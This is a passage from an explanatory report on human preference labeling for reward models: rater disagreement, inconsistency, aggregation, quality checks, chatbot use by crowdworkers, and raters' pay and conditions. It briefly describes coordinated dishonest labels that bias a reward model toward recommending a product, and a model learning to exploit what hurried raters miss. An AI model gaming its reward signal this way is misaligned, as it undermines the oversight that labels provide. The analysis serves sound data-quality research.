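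Raters can also share a mistake, and a majority vote can't correct one that most of them make. In OpenAI's 2019 summary task, raters agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the researchers, though this gap is weak evidence on its own because the researchers labeled only 100 items per task. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the original post, and the researchers suspected that raters had been checking mainly for copied text because this was quick.

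### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues looked at what the disputed pairs had in common. They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. By this standard, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 were divided. From samples of these pairs they derived ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
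| Unclear task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
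| Errors | False claims, broken text and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because disagreement over one pair of answers can have several causes. For example, a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. When a user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server's virtues and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

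Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors, but their evidence only partly supports this. They inferred the causes by examining the examples, and when two responses differ in length, a careless click looks the same as a preference for short answers. When three of the researchers classified the same new samples, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Asking the original raters to judge the pairs again would have helped to separate preference from carelessness.

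### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" labels to test models. The sample is small, but if people reverse or withdraw that many of their own choices, stable differences in taste can't explain all the disagreement between raters.

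Judgments of similarity, like judgments of preference, can be unstable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were and later saw some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating, on a five-point scale, in 16 of 24 cases.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored answers from AI models, and 136 of 683 pairs of scores (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was, and 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) differed by at least 15 points.

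These percentages overstate how clearly people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases had both the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, a different score may have been a fair judgment of a different answer. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, people's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29.2% of the time and by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

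The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. It is 54.9% in an appendix analysis that uses a much larger pool and the same similarity threshold.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label may not record a preference at all. They distinguish four kinds of response and recommend a different treatment for each. To illustrate them, they classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart:

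- Non-attitudes (25 cases): the rater has no real opinion but fills in the form anyway. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers would discard such labels or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences (14 cases): the rater forms an opinion on the spot, depending on what stands out. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Here they recommend asking a better question and interpreting the labels with caution.
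- Measurement artifacts (4 cases): the rater misreads the answer or the task. An answer that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1. The remedy is to fix the form or screen the raters.
- Genuine preferences (1 case): the rater has a real view, even if it isn't fully settled. An answer agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85. These labels are suitable for training, including with methods that preserve differences between people.

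The researchers chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common they are among all labels. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, and classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. But a rater might have scored a greeting low because the conversation had been annoying.

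### Removing inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured this inconsistency differently from the repeated scores. They compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random selections of that person's scores. A rater who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones can therefore count as inconsistent.

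Filtering out the less consistent half of the raters also makes the labels stricter, because the other half scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. That may improve the labels or bias them, depending on which group was right. The researchers didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered labels, and they call it an open question whether doing so would help.

One objection is that developers can already address this problem by adding parameters to a reward model for each rater's habits and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no single noise model fits all four kinds of response, because a non-attitude contains no information about values while a constructed preference contains some. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans towards permissive judgments instead of canceling out. The second point is weaker, since a parameter for each rater's leniency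 could represent a consistent lean.

Another objection is that raters weren't paying attention. The researchers answer that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and subject. But someone can pass a check and stop reading carefully later, and people probably pay less attention to greetings than to political questions.

A rater's fluent reason is weak evidence of a considered choice. In Wu's experiment, participants had to justify each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which was factually wrong, as "specific and accurate". The page didn't show the two answers side by side,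 so participants may have forgotten which was which or trusted the page. The experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen differently a second time.

### Majority vote or the full distribution

When several raters label a pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice, but they can instead train on the fraction of raters who prefer each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) both do this. The 2026 paper counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so if two raters prefer A, one prefers B and one calls a tie, A gets 62.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss for a 62.5% share is lowest when A scores about 0.5 points higher than B. With a majority label for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

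*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people systematically disagree, the distribution of their labels is the ground truth a model should learn. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups.

A reward model trained on every rater's vote can still fail to show which pairs raters disagreed about. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on majority labels and others on each rater's label separately, which has the same effect as training on vote shares. Both kinds scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. The researchers then tested whether small score differences could identify divided pairs. The Bradley-Terry models reached only 0.44 to 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

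An ordinary reward model gives each answer only one number, which is part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues had their model predict an average and a spread instead. In their method, a difference below 0.5 points counts as a tie and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. If two answers have equal averages and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts a tie for 68% of raters and a strong preference for almost none. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts a tie for 20% and a strong preference, one way or the other, for 45%. An ordinary reward model gives the two answers equal scores in both cases.

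This raised the detection score to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without making the model worse at predicting individual choices. A related method reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These gains are modest, and the researchers didn't train an assistant with the new reward models.

Small panels also estimate the distribution of opinion poorly. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will pick B 35% of the time. All three will agree 28% of the time, making a disputed pair look settled. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found in *Same Target, Different Basins* that with few votes per item, training on individual votes as ordinary labels worked better than training on the vote shares. With full distributions, the two methods did equally well. Their raters labeled images, so the result may not apply to preferences.

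Developers can choose between these methods later only if they store each rater's label. NVIDIA first released HelpSteer2 with only average scores, then later released the individual labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels makes it possible to study why raters disagree.

Individual labels still don't show whether raters consistently disagree with each other or whether each person's answers change. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. At a 5% rate, a job with 10,000 labels needs 500 more. The repeats give a useful estimate of consistency for the whole dataset but only a rough one for each rater. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 70% could easily score 60% or 80%.

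## Quality checks, and what audits find about careless or dishonest labeling

A rater who clicks at random and a careful rater with unusual taste both disagree with their colleagues. Quality control has to remove the random clicker and keep the careful dissenter, and no single check does this reliably. Most campaigns therefore combine several:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
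| Qualification test before hiring | People who can't do the task | People who work carefully only during the test |
| Training round with corrections | Misread guidelines | Carelessness that starts with the paid work |
| Gold items among the real ones | Random clicking | Errors on harder items, and most chatbot use |
| Overlapping labels from several raters | One person's slips | Mistakes that most raters share |
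| Review by senior raters | Subtle errors and poor reasons | Work outside the sample, and the reviewer's own bias |
| Statistical flags, such as speed or one-sided clicking | Rushing and automated clicking | Slow, plausible cheating |
| Feedback | Honest misunderstandings | Deliberate cheating |
| Removal of a rater, often with all their labels | Persistent bad work | Cheats whom the other checks didn't expose |

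### How PLLuM supervised its raters

The group of research institutions that built PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, used nearly all of these checks. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) report in *PLLuM* that 70 people applied to be outside raters. Applicants scored answers, corrected flawed ones, wrote better ones and explained their low scores. The project selected those whose scores matched expert labels and whose explanations were clear.

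All raters, including the project staff who made up about 40% of the team, then labeled 100 gold items in a pilot round. The raters received individual reports and discussed their errors in groups. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough moved on to real work.

Senior reviewers spot-checked every batch after that. If a rater skipped unusually many items, the reviewers looked at how difficult the items were and how much work the rater had. If similar prompts had received conflicting labels, they looked for a gap in the guidelines. Raters could skip at most 40% of ranking tasks and 5% of scoring tasks. Such caps stop raters from avoiding all the hard items, but a rater who has reached the cap may have to guess.

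Statistical flags also need this kind of follow-up. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) suggest in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that raters may have favored the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

### When a gold item tests for an opinion

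Suppose a rater must get at least eight of ten gold items right, and each item has two options. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time. But the test also fails about 7% of careful raters, if they have a 90% chance of getting each item right.

Developers need gold items with defensible answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took four test questions from items on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. This makes a wrong answer hard to excuse, but it also selects easy items. A rater who passes has understood the task but may still do badly on close calls.

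Gold items can do harm when the "known" answer is only the designer's opinion. For example, a set might have 20 gold items and a pass mark of 80%. In 16 of them, one answer contains a clear factual error. The other four are personal questions, such as whether to text a sister who didn't send a wedding invitation. For these, the designer prefers answers that first ask how the user feels, but this preference isn't in the guidelines.

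| | Factual items correct | Personal items "correct" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who prefers practical advice | 15 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 75% |
| Ben, who shares the designer's taste | 13 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 85% |

The developer removes Ana, the more careful reader, and keeps Ben. Agreement among the remaining raters probably rises, so the decision looks like an improvement.

The developer could avoid this by using only the factual items as gold. If it wants the assistant to ask about feelings first, it should put that rule in the guidelines and train raters to apply it. The four personal items would then be a fair test of whether they do.

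### How HelpSteer filters disagreement

At least three people scored each answer in *HelpSteer2* from 0 to 4, and two more scored it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Answers had an average of 3.41 raters, which implies that about a fifth of them went to five people. NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed most.

NVIDIA's vendor, Scale AI, had people review every label at least twice, and removed labels from raters who it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA then dropped about 10% of samples because their remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Together, the filters removed about half of the labels.

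Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 in the finished dataset. NVIDIA and Scale AI also clarified the guidelines during the project, so some of the increase may come from better labeling.

HelpSteer2-Preference separates the two effects more clearly. Three to five raters compared the same two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero option. NVIDIA again kept the three closest labels and dropped the pair if they were more than two points apart. For example, if four raters enter −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so NVIDIA drops the pair. This filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Also excluding the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. No one relabeled any pairs between these measurements, so the whole increase came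 from selection.

This kind of filter can produce agreement even from random choices. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three of them always match, and keeping those three gives perfect agreement. NVIDIA's raters agreed much more than chance would predict, as the unfiltered 0.489 shows. But the filtered figure is weak evidence of how carefully they worked, so developers should publish both figures.

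*HelpSteer3-Preference* used the same rule with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. It was stricter about bad answers, dropping a pair if even one rater said neither answer was valid. Its kappa of 0.89 was also calculated on filtered labels.

### An AI audit of written reasons

In PrivacyAlign, the average rater contributed only about six annotations, too few for gold items or agreement rates to reveal much about any one person. Tamber and colleagues instead had a language model audit the reason that each rater wrote. The model scored how specific the reason was and checked three other things:

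- whether the reason supported the answer the rater had chosen;
- whether it contradicted the boxes the rater had ticked;
- whether the details it mentioned appeared in the text.

If a rater wrote that answer B revealed a job loss when only answer A mentioned one, the audit would flag the reason. The researchers manually reviewed the work of raters who had many flagged reasons. When they confirmed poor work, they removed all of that rater's annotations. They also removed clearly rushed work.

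The audit can penalize raters who judge well but explain their choices briefly. Its instructions call for marking down reasons that give specific content for only one answer, but "A tells his boss about the diagnosis" may be all a rater needs to say to explain a preference for B. The manual review gives such raters some protection. The audit can also pass raters who judge poorly if they use chatbots, which easily write specific, balanced reasons for either choice.

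### How many online workers use chatbots

In an early study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a text classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) used a language model for a summarization task, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Summaries are easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the share could be quite different among people who only compare answers.

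Xu and Malkin ran their own test in July and August 2025 with a survey about drones and privacy. They recorded what 250 people in the United States typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, people who pasted an answer to every open question, and people who admitted using AI.

| Group | People | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
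| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5%, judged by other signs |

The gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. The differences within Prolific are based on counts of four, one and zero people, so they are weak evidence that asking people not to use AI works. Everyone had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a good record on MTurk seems to provide almost no safeguard. Anthropic recruited many of the raters for its 2022 assistant on MTurk, but that was before ChatGPT, so the 2025 figure doesn't apply to its data.

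Nobody knows the error rate of these flags, because Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot. Two researchers who read the answers considered 11 of the flagged participants genuine and suspected six others who hadn't been flagged. On Prolific, everyone denied using AI, including the people whose copying and pasting had raised suspicion.

The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered the question correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. If so, simple comprehension checks still catch some of these participants.

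Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected chatbot use but didn't produce good data. Almost 30% of the workers who couldn't paste gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% had no keystroke records, perhaps because they had switched off the tracking script.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written with AI. That figure doesn't measure how many answers were affected. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusual speed, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Seventeen had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. These clues are unreliable, so some of those workers may have done nothing wrong.

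### Shared and rented accounts

When several people share an account, or someone who passed the qualification test rents theirs out, a passing score no longer shows that the person doing the work is qualified. Banning someone for cheating achieves little if they can return under another name.

In Xu and Malkin's main MTurk group, 20 of 49 participants shared the first three of the four parts of their internet address with another participant. Nobody in the matching Prolific group did. The researchers say this may indicate coordinated participation. It doesn't prove that anyone shared or rented an account, since unrelated people can connect through the same network or privacy service. The check also wouldn't catch someone who rents an account and connects from an unrelated address. A developer could repeat part of the qualification test without warning, but a worker might pass it by using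 a chatbot.

### Why a chatbot's choice is hard to detect

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that detectors built for text are unsuitable for multiple-choice labels, because a click on "A is better" has no vocabulary or punctuation to analyze. A rater who copies a good chatbot's answers will also pass most gold items. Two raters who consult the same chatbot will nearly always agree, so an agreement check may rank them among the best on the team.

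One proposed check, a form of peer prediction, evaluates raters by how their answers relate to one another's, without needing correct answers. The developer collects some labels from chatbots itself, then checks whether raters still agree with one another in ways that those labels don't explain.

Two careful raters might each choose B for 20 of 100 pairs in which the chatbot chooses A. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose B for about four of those pairs. If they both choose B for 14, they have probably both noticed something that the chatbot's choices don't reflect. Raters who copy the chatbot choose A every time, so their labels contain no such extra agreement.

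Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that their method works under certain assumptions about how raters cheat, and report that it detected low-effort cheating in real datasets. The method needs overlapping labels, which many campaigns don't collect. A careful rater with unusual tastes could also score badly, because few other raters would share the same exceptions.

NVIDIA prohibited HelpSteer3 raters from using language models but let them search the internet. Raters had to justify each choice in one or two sentences, which gives reviewers some text to examine, but they could have a chatbot write that too. If the developer didn't notice, it would be paying for AI feedback presented as human judgment.

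### How much damage bad labels do

Random clicks mostly weaken the training signal. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A 88% of the time, which is a lead of 2 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. If 20% of all labels are random clicks, A's share falls to about 80% and its lead to 1.4 points. A still wins, and more data can partly make up for the noise.

Coordinated labels can do more harm in much smaller numbers. Suppose that only 200 comparisons in a dataset of 100,000 concern a certain product, and that honest raters are evenly split on whether answers should recommend it. If dishonest raters supply 100 of those 200 labels and always favor the recommendation, answers that recommend the product win 75% of the time, which gives them a lead of about 1.1 points in the reward model's score. The dishonest labels make up only 0.1% of the dataset, so they would barely change the overall agreement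 rate. RLHF would then reward the assistant for recommending the product, though how much its behavior changed would also depend on how often the product came up in training.

Comparisons of real datasets suggest that label quality matters, but they don't show how many bad labels are too many. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each of four human-labeled datasets and tested the resulting reward models on difficult chat comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The one trained on HelpSteer2 reached 80% accuracy, compared with 55 to 60% for those trained on Anthropic's data, Open Assistant and the first HelpSteer. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and rating scales, so cleaner labels may explain only part of the gap. Geng and colleagues' experiments suggest that an assistant can still improve when many labels are wrong.

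A developer could measure the effect of bad labels directly by reversing a known share of the labels in one dataset and retraining both the reward model and the assistant. The developer would need to test both scattered errors and errors concentrated on one subject, because the same number of bad labels could have very different effects depending on how they are distributed.

### What strict filtering removes

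Suppose 80% of raters firmly prefer B and 20% firmly prefer A, purely as a matter of taste. If five people judge each such pair and the developer keeps the three labels closest to one another, those three always agree, so the finished dataset contains no disagreement. The minority's preferred response wins only 6% of the pairs, although 20% of raters prefer it.

NVIDIA's researchers recognized this problem, noting that raters' scores can differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding. They chose the two-point limit for HelpSteer2 as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. The reward model's strong test results don't show whether that compromise was right, because the test marks one answer in each pair as better and so can't measure whether a model has lost a legitimate minority view.

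Annotators disagree often enough that a filter removing every pair Zhang and colleagues counted as divided would discard 39% of MultiPref. This may be acceptable for a model that checks facts. It is harder to defend for one that decides what counts as toxic if, as Kraus and Kroll argue, training data should represent the users who need to agree with a model's decisions.

Developers can be strict about carelessness without penalizing dissent. Working impossibly fast, failing factual gold items and citing nonexistent text as a reason for a choice are better grounds for removing a labeler than a low agreement rate. Repeating items also helps, because a dissenter who makes the same unusual choice each time is probably not clicking at random.

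## Pay, time pressure, fatigue and total cost

Even a careful rater may rush if the vendor pays for five minutes and the task takes ten. A speed check would then penalize the rater for rushing, although the vendor set the limit. Outsiders learn about these conditions mostly from workers, through surveys, interviews and lawsuits. The companies have records of hours and payments but seldom publish more than advertised rates and replies to accusations.

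### What US data workers say they earn

In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, reports a survey it ran with TechEquity, an advocacy group, between April and July 2025. Alphabet Workers Union (2025), a local branch of the same union, announced the results that September. The organizers recruited 160 respondents through social media and worker networks, and 15 of them also gave interviews.

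The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Pay depended on the type of contract:

| Type of contract | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Contractors earn almost as much per paid hour as full-time employees, but more of their hours are unpaid. Of the contractors, 56% said they were not paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Among all respondents, 53% said they were not paid for the tests that qualify them for a job.

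Waiting for tasks also lowers real pay. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid for that time. For someone working the median 29 hours a week at the median wage of $15 an hour, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the hourly rate to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. One respondent in Missouri gave the state's minimum wage at the time as $13.75. Only 22 respondents had worked out their hourly rate including waiting time, and 16 of them believed it had at some point fallen below the minimum wage.

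These figures describe the respondents, not the whole workforce. A union that is organizing data workers recruited them partly through its own contacts, and people with complaints had more reason to take part. Nobody checked the answers against pay slips. The report also contains inconsistencies, such as giving the share of contractors as 19% in one place and 23% in another. Respondents included search raters, writers and content moderators, so the $15 figure isn't specific to people who compare an assistant's answers.

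WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on a larger survey, of more than 5,000 people who do data work through online platforms, and describes a rather different group. About 73% were "explorers", who often work only temporarily or occasionally. Some older participants treated the tasks as a pastime. Low pay and unpaid waiting matter less to them than to the 45% of the union's respondents who had no other job.

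### What specialist platforms pay

Developers now also hire through platforms that recruit professionals, the best known of which are Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier. Their advertised rates vary widely. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which draws on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, lists several of Outlier's rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) covers the upper end of the market. Lu (2025) compiles figures in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, a post on a recruiting company's blog.

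| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, Outlier | up to $7.50 | Infobae |
| Swahili speakers in Tanzania, Outlier | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Lawyers, Mercor, 2025 | $110–130 | Lu |
| Primary care doctors, Mercor, 2025 | $130–170 | Lu |
| Doctors in the United States, Outlier | up to $180 | Infobae |
| Civil rights lawyers, October 2026 | $400 | PYMNTS |

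Outlier's top rate for an American doctor is 24 times its top rate for a Tagalog speaker, but the two do different work, so the gap reflects both profession and country. Scale says in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* that its rates reflect skills, project details and location, and that workers know the rate before they accept a task.

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. Lu repeats 2025 figures for Mercor of more than 30,000 contractors, an average of $95 an hour and payments of over $1.5 million a day, which works out to about $50 per contractor per day, or roughly half an hour of paid work. By August 2026, Mercor said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or less than an hour and a half of work at the 2025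 rate. Some contractors probably have full days of paid work while many others have none.

Advertised rates can also cover only part of the job. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe) describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier and corrected the model's reasoning. The advertised $50 an hour applied to writing problems, but about half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If the model solved a problem too quickly, the friend earned nothing for it. At these rates, someone who splits their time equally between writing and reviewing averages $37.50 an hour, or about $29 if a third of the writing time goes to problems that the model solves too quickly. These averages leave out the friend's roughly three hours of unpaid preparation. The account is second-hand and covers one person's work.

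### Projects that end without warning

The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a former journalist who asked for a pseudonym. She joined a Mercor project with several hundred people. The workers wrote prompts and ideal answers, then listed what made each answer good. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was over. Katya had planned to use the money for a deposit on an apartment. Mercor then offered her a job evaluating chatbot conversations, with an introductory call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

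Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* describes a PhD graduate who joined a Mercor project at $55 an hour that ended after two weeks. The Turkish news site bianet reports that a team of 30 at the Russian company Yandex learned by email that its two-year project was over.

Sometimes a project closes and the same work returns at lower pay. Infobae reports that a designer labeled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project closed, and that the work reappeared days later under another name at $16. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes Mercor contractors who made a similar accusation in November 2025.

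These accounts are consistent, but news sites often repeat one another's interviews, so there are fewer independent witnesses than articles. The accounts do fit how developers buy data. A developer that changes its plans can end a project within a day, and contractors have no notice period.

Individual workers can also lose access. In the union's survey, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker waited three months for a manager to reverse what looked like an automated decision. Another says in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that Outlier suspended the account before paying out $20 to $30 in earnings. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. According to Infobae, the platform's terms let it delay payment during an investigation and close an account immediately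 for any reason. Vendors need some power like this to remove cheats, but honest raters can lose work and pay when an automated check flags them by mistake.

### What happens when time runs out

Many vendors assign each task an average estimated time, which 69% of the union's respondents had to meet. More than half of those workers said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week.

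Skipping protects a rater's pay and avoids a rushed label, but it can also distort the dataset. Long answers take longer to check, so raters under time pressure are most likely to skip them. The reward model then gets fewer examples of the answers that are hardest to judge.

Some workers say they aren't paid for all the time they work. A rater at the vendor Telus said they might have five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and that if the check takes ten minutes, Telus pays for only five. A former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour, with no pay for the time already spent. The same worker had two-hour slots to provoke a model into giving a bad answer, and earned nothing if it didn't give one.

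The time allowed per task can also shrink during a project. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria said that the client sharply cut the limit soon after she started, and that she received no pay for tasks that ran over it. Meanwhile, the workforce tripled. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours over her last two weeks. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing the screen, hoping to catch a task before someone else did.

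Some raters were reportedly told to trade accuracy for speed. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for the vendor GlobalLogic, said managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's assistant, when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long. If his account is right, some ratings of Gemini partly reflect Gemini's own answers, even though the raters followed their instructions.

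### Hourly pay, per-task pay and mixed systems

The incentives depend on who bears the cost of a slow task. Take a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour and a comparison that should take six minutes, so that each comparison is worth $2.50. The table shows what a rater earns per hour of actual work under four systems:

| Time the rater spends | Hourly pay | $2.50 per task | Hourly pay, up to six minutes | Hourly pay, nothing after six minutes |
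|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $25 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 6 minutes | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 12 minutes | $25 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $0 |

Per-task pay rewards speed. A rater who glances at the answers and clicks after three minutes doubles their hourly income, while one who takes the time to check a disputed fact halves it. Hourly pay removes this pressure but gives raters some reason to stretch the work, so vendors set time limits and use monitoring software.

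Time limits on hourly work can recreate the worst feature of per-task pay. A rater who is nominally paid by the hour, but for no more than six minutes per task, gains nothing by working faster and goes unpaid for any extra time a difficult comparison takes. If the task expires without pay, a rater who is nearly out of time has a financial reason to submit any answer.

In Anthropic's 2022 campaign, raters paid per task produced far more comparisons per person than raters paid by the hour. The two groups came from different platforms, so the payment method may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic didn't report whether the per-task group's labels were worse.

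Bonuses can have a stronger effect than the base rate. Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to interviews by the researcher Thomas Le Bonniec cited in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Working all 24 hours would leave just over seven minutes per task, and taking eight hours off would leave less than five. That may be manageable if the tasks are short. But a rater who completes only 199 tasks gets no bonus, so a tired rater close to the target has a strong incentive to keep clicking.

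### Does time pressure make the labels worse?

Workers can reliably describe these rules, but they are less reliable on how much the rules affect the data, because raters seldom learn which of their labels were wrong. Still, the union's report concludes that lack of control over the work leads to riskier AI systems. US legislators similarly warned, in a letter quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, that poor conditions could undermine accuracy and introduce bias. Neither the survey nor the interviews compared labels made under different time limits.

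The link is plausible, since checking a long answer requires reading it, and a model may learn to exploit what hurried raters overlook. But time spent is a poor measure of care, because a rater may be fast from practice or slow from consulting a chatbot. Raters who used the claim-by-claim interface were slower and matched the existing labels slightly more often, but the layout itself could have caused both differences.

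Fatigue is even harder to judge from testimony. Katya worked until she could no longer stay awake, and a worker on Mechanical Turk described starting work at 3 a.m. because well-paid tasks had appeared overnight. According to bianet, researchers at Utrecht University have linked unpredictable work to distress and burnout, mainly among people doing simpler, low-paid online tasks. These findings concern workers' health, and they leave open whether a distressed rater still chooses the better answer or stops noticing errors after the second hour.

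A vendor could look for fatigue in records it already has. If it places factual gold items at random throughout each session, it could compare accuracy in the first hour with accuracy in the fourth. Random placement matters because raters may take easy tasks first and leave difficult ones for later. The vendor would also have to follow the same raters through the session, since those who stay for four hours may differ from those who leave after one.

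Measuring how time limits affect accuracy requires an experiment. The vendor would randomly assign raters either three or six minutes for the same comparisons, keep their hourly pay equal, and pay both groups for any extra time they took. If it paid only for the allotted time, it couldn't tell whether accuracy fell because of the deadline or the lost income.

### Lawsuits, complaints and official inquiries

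Most of the American lawsuits turn on whether raters are employees or independent contractors. In California, as King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* explains, the answer determines whether they have a right to the minimum wage, overtime pay, breaks and reimbursement of expenses. The main cases and inquiries stood as follows in November 2026:

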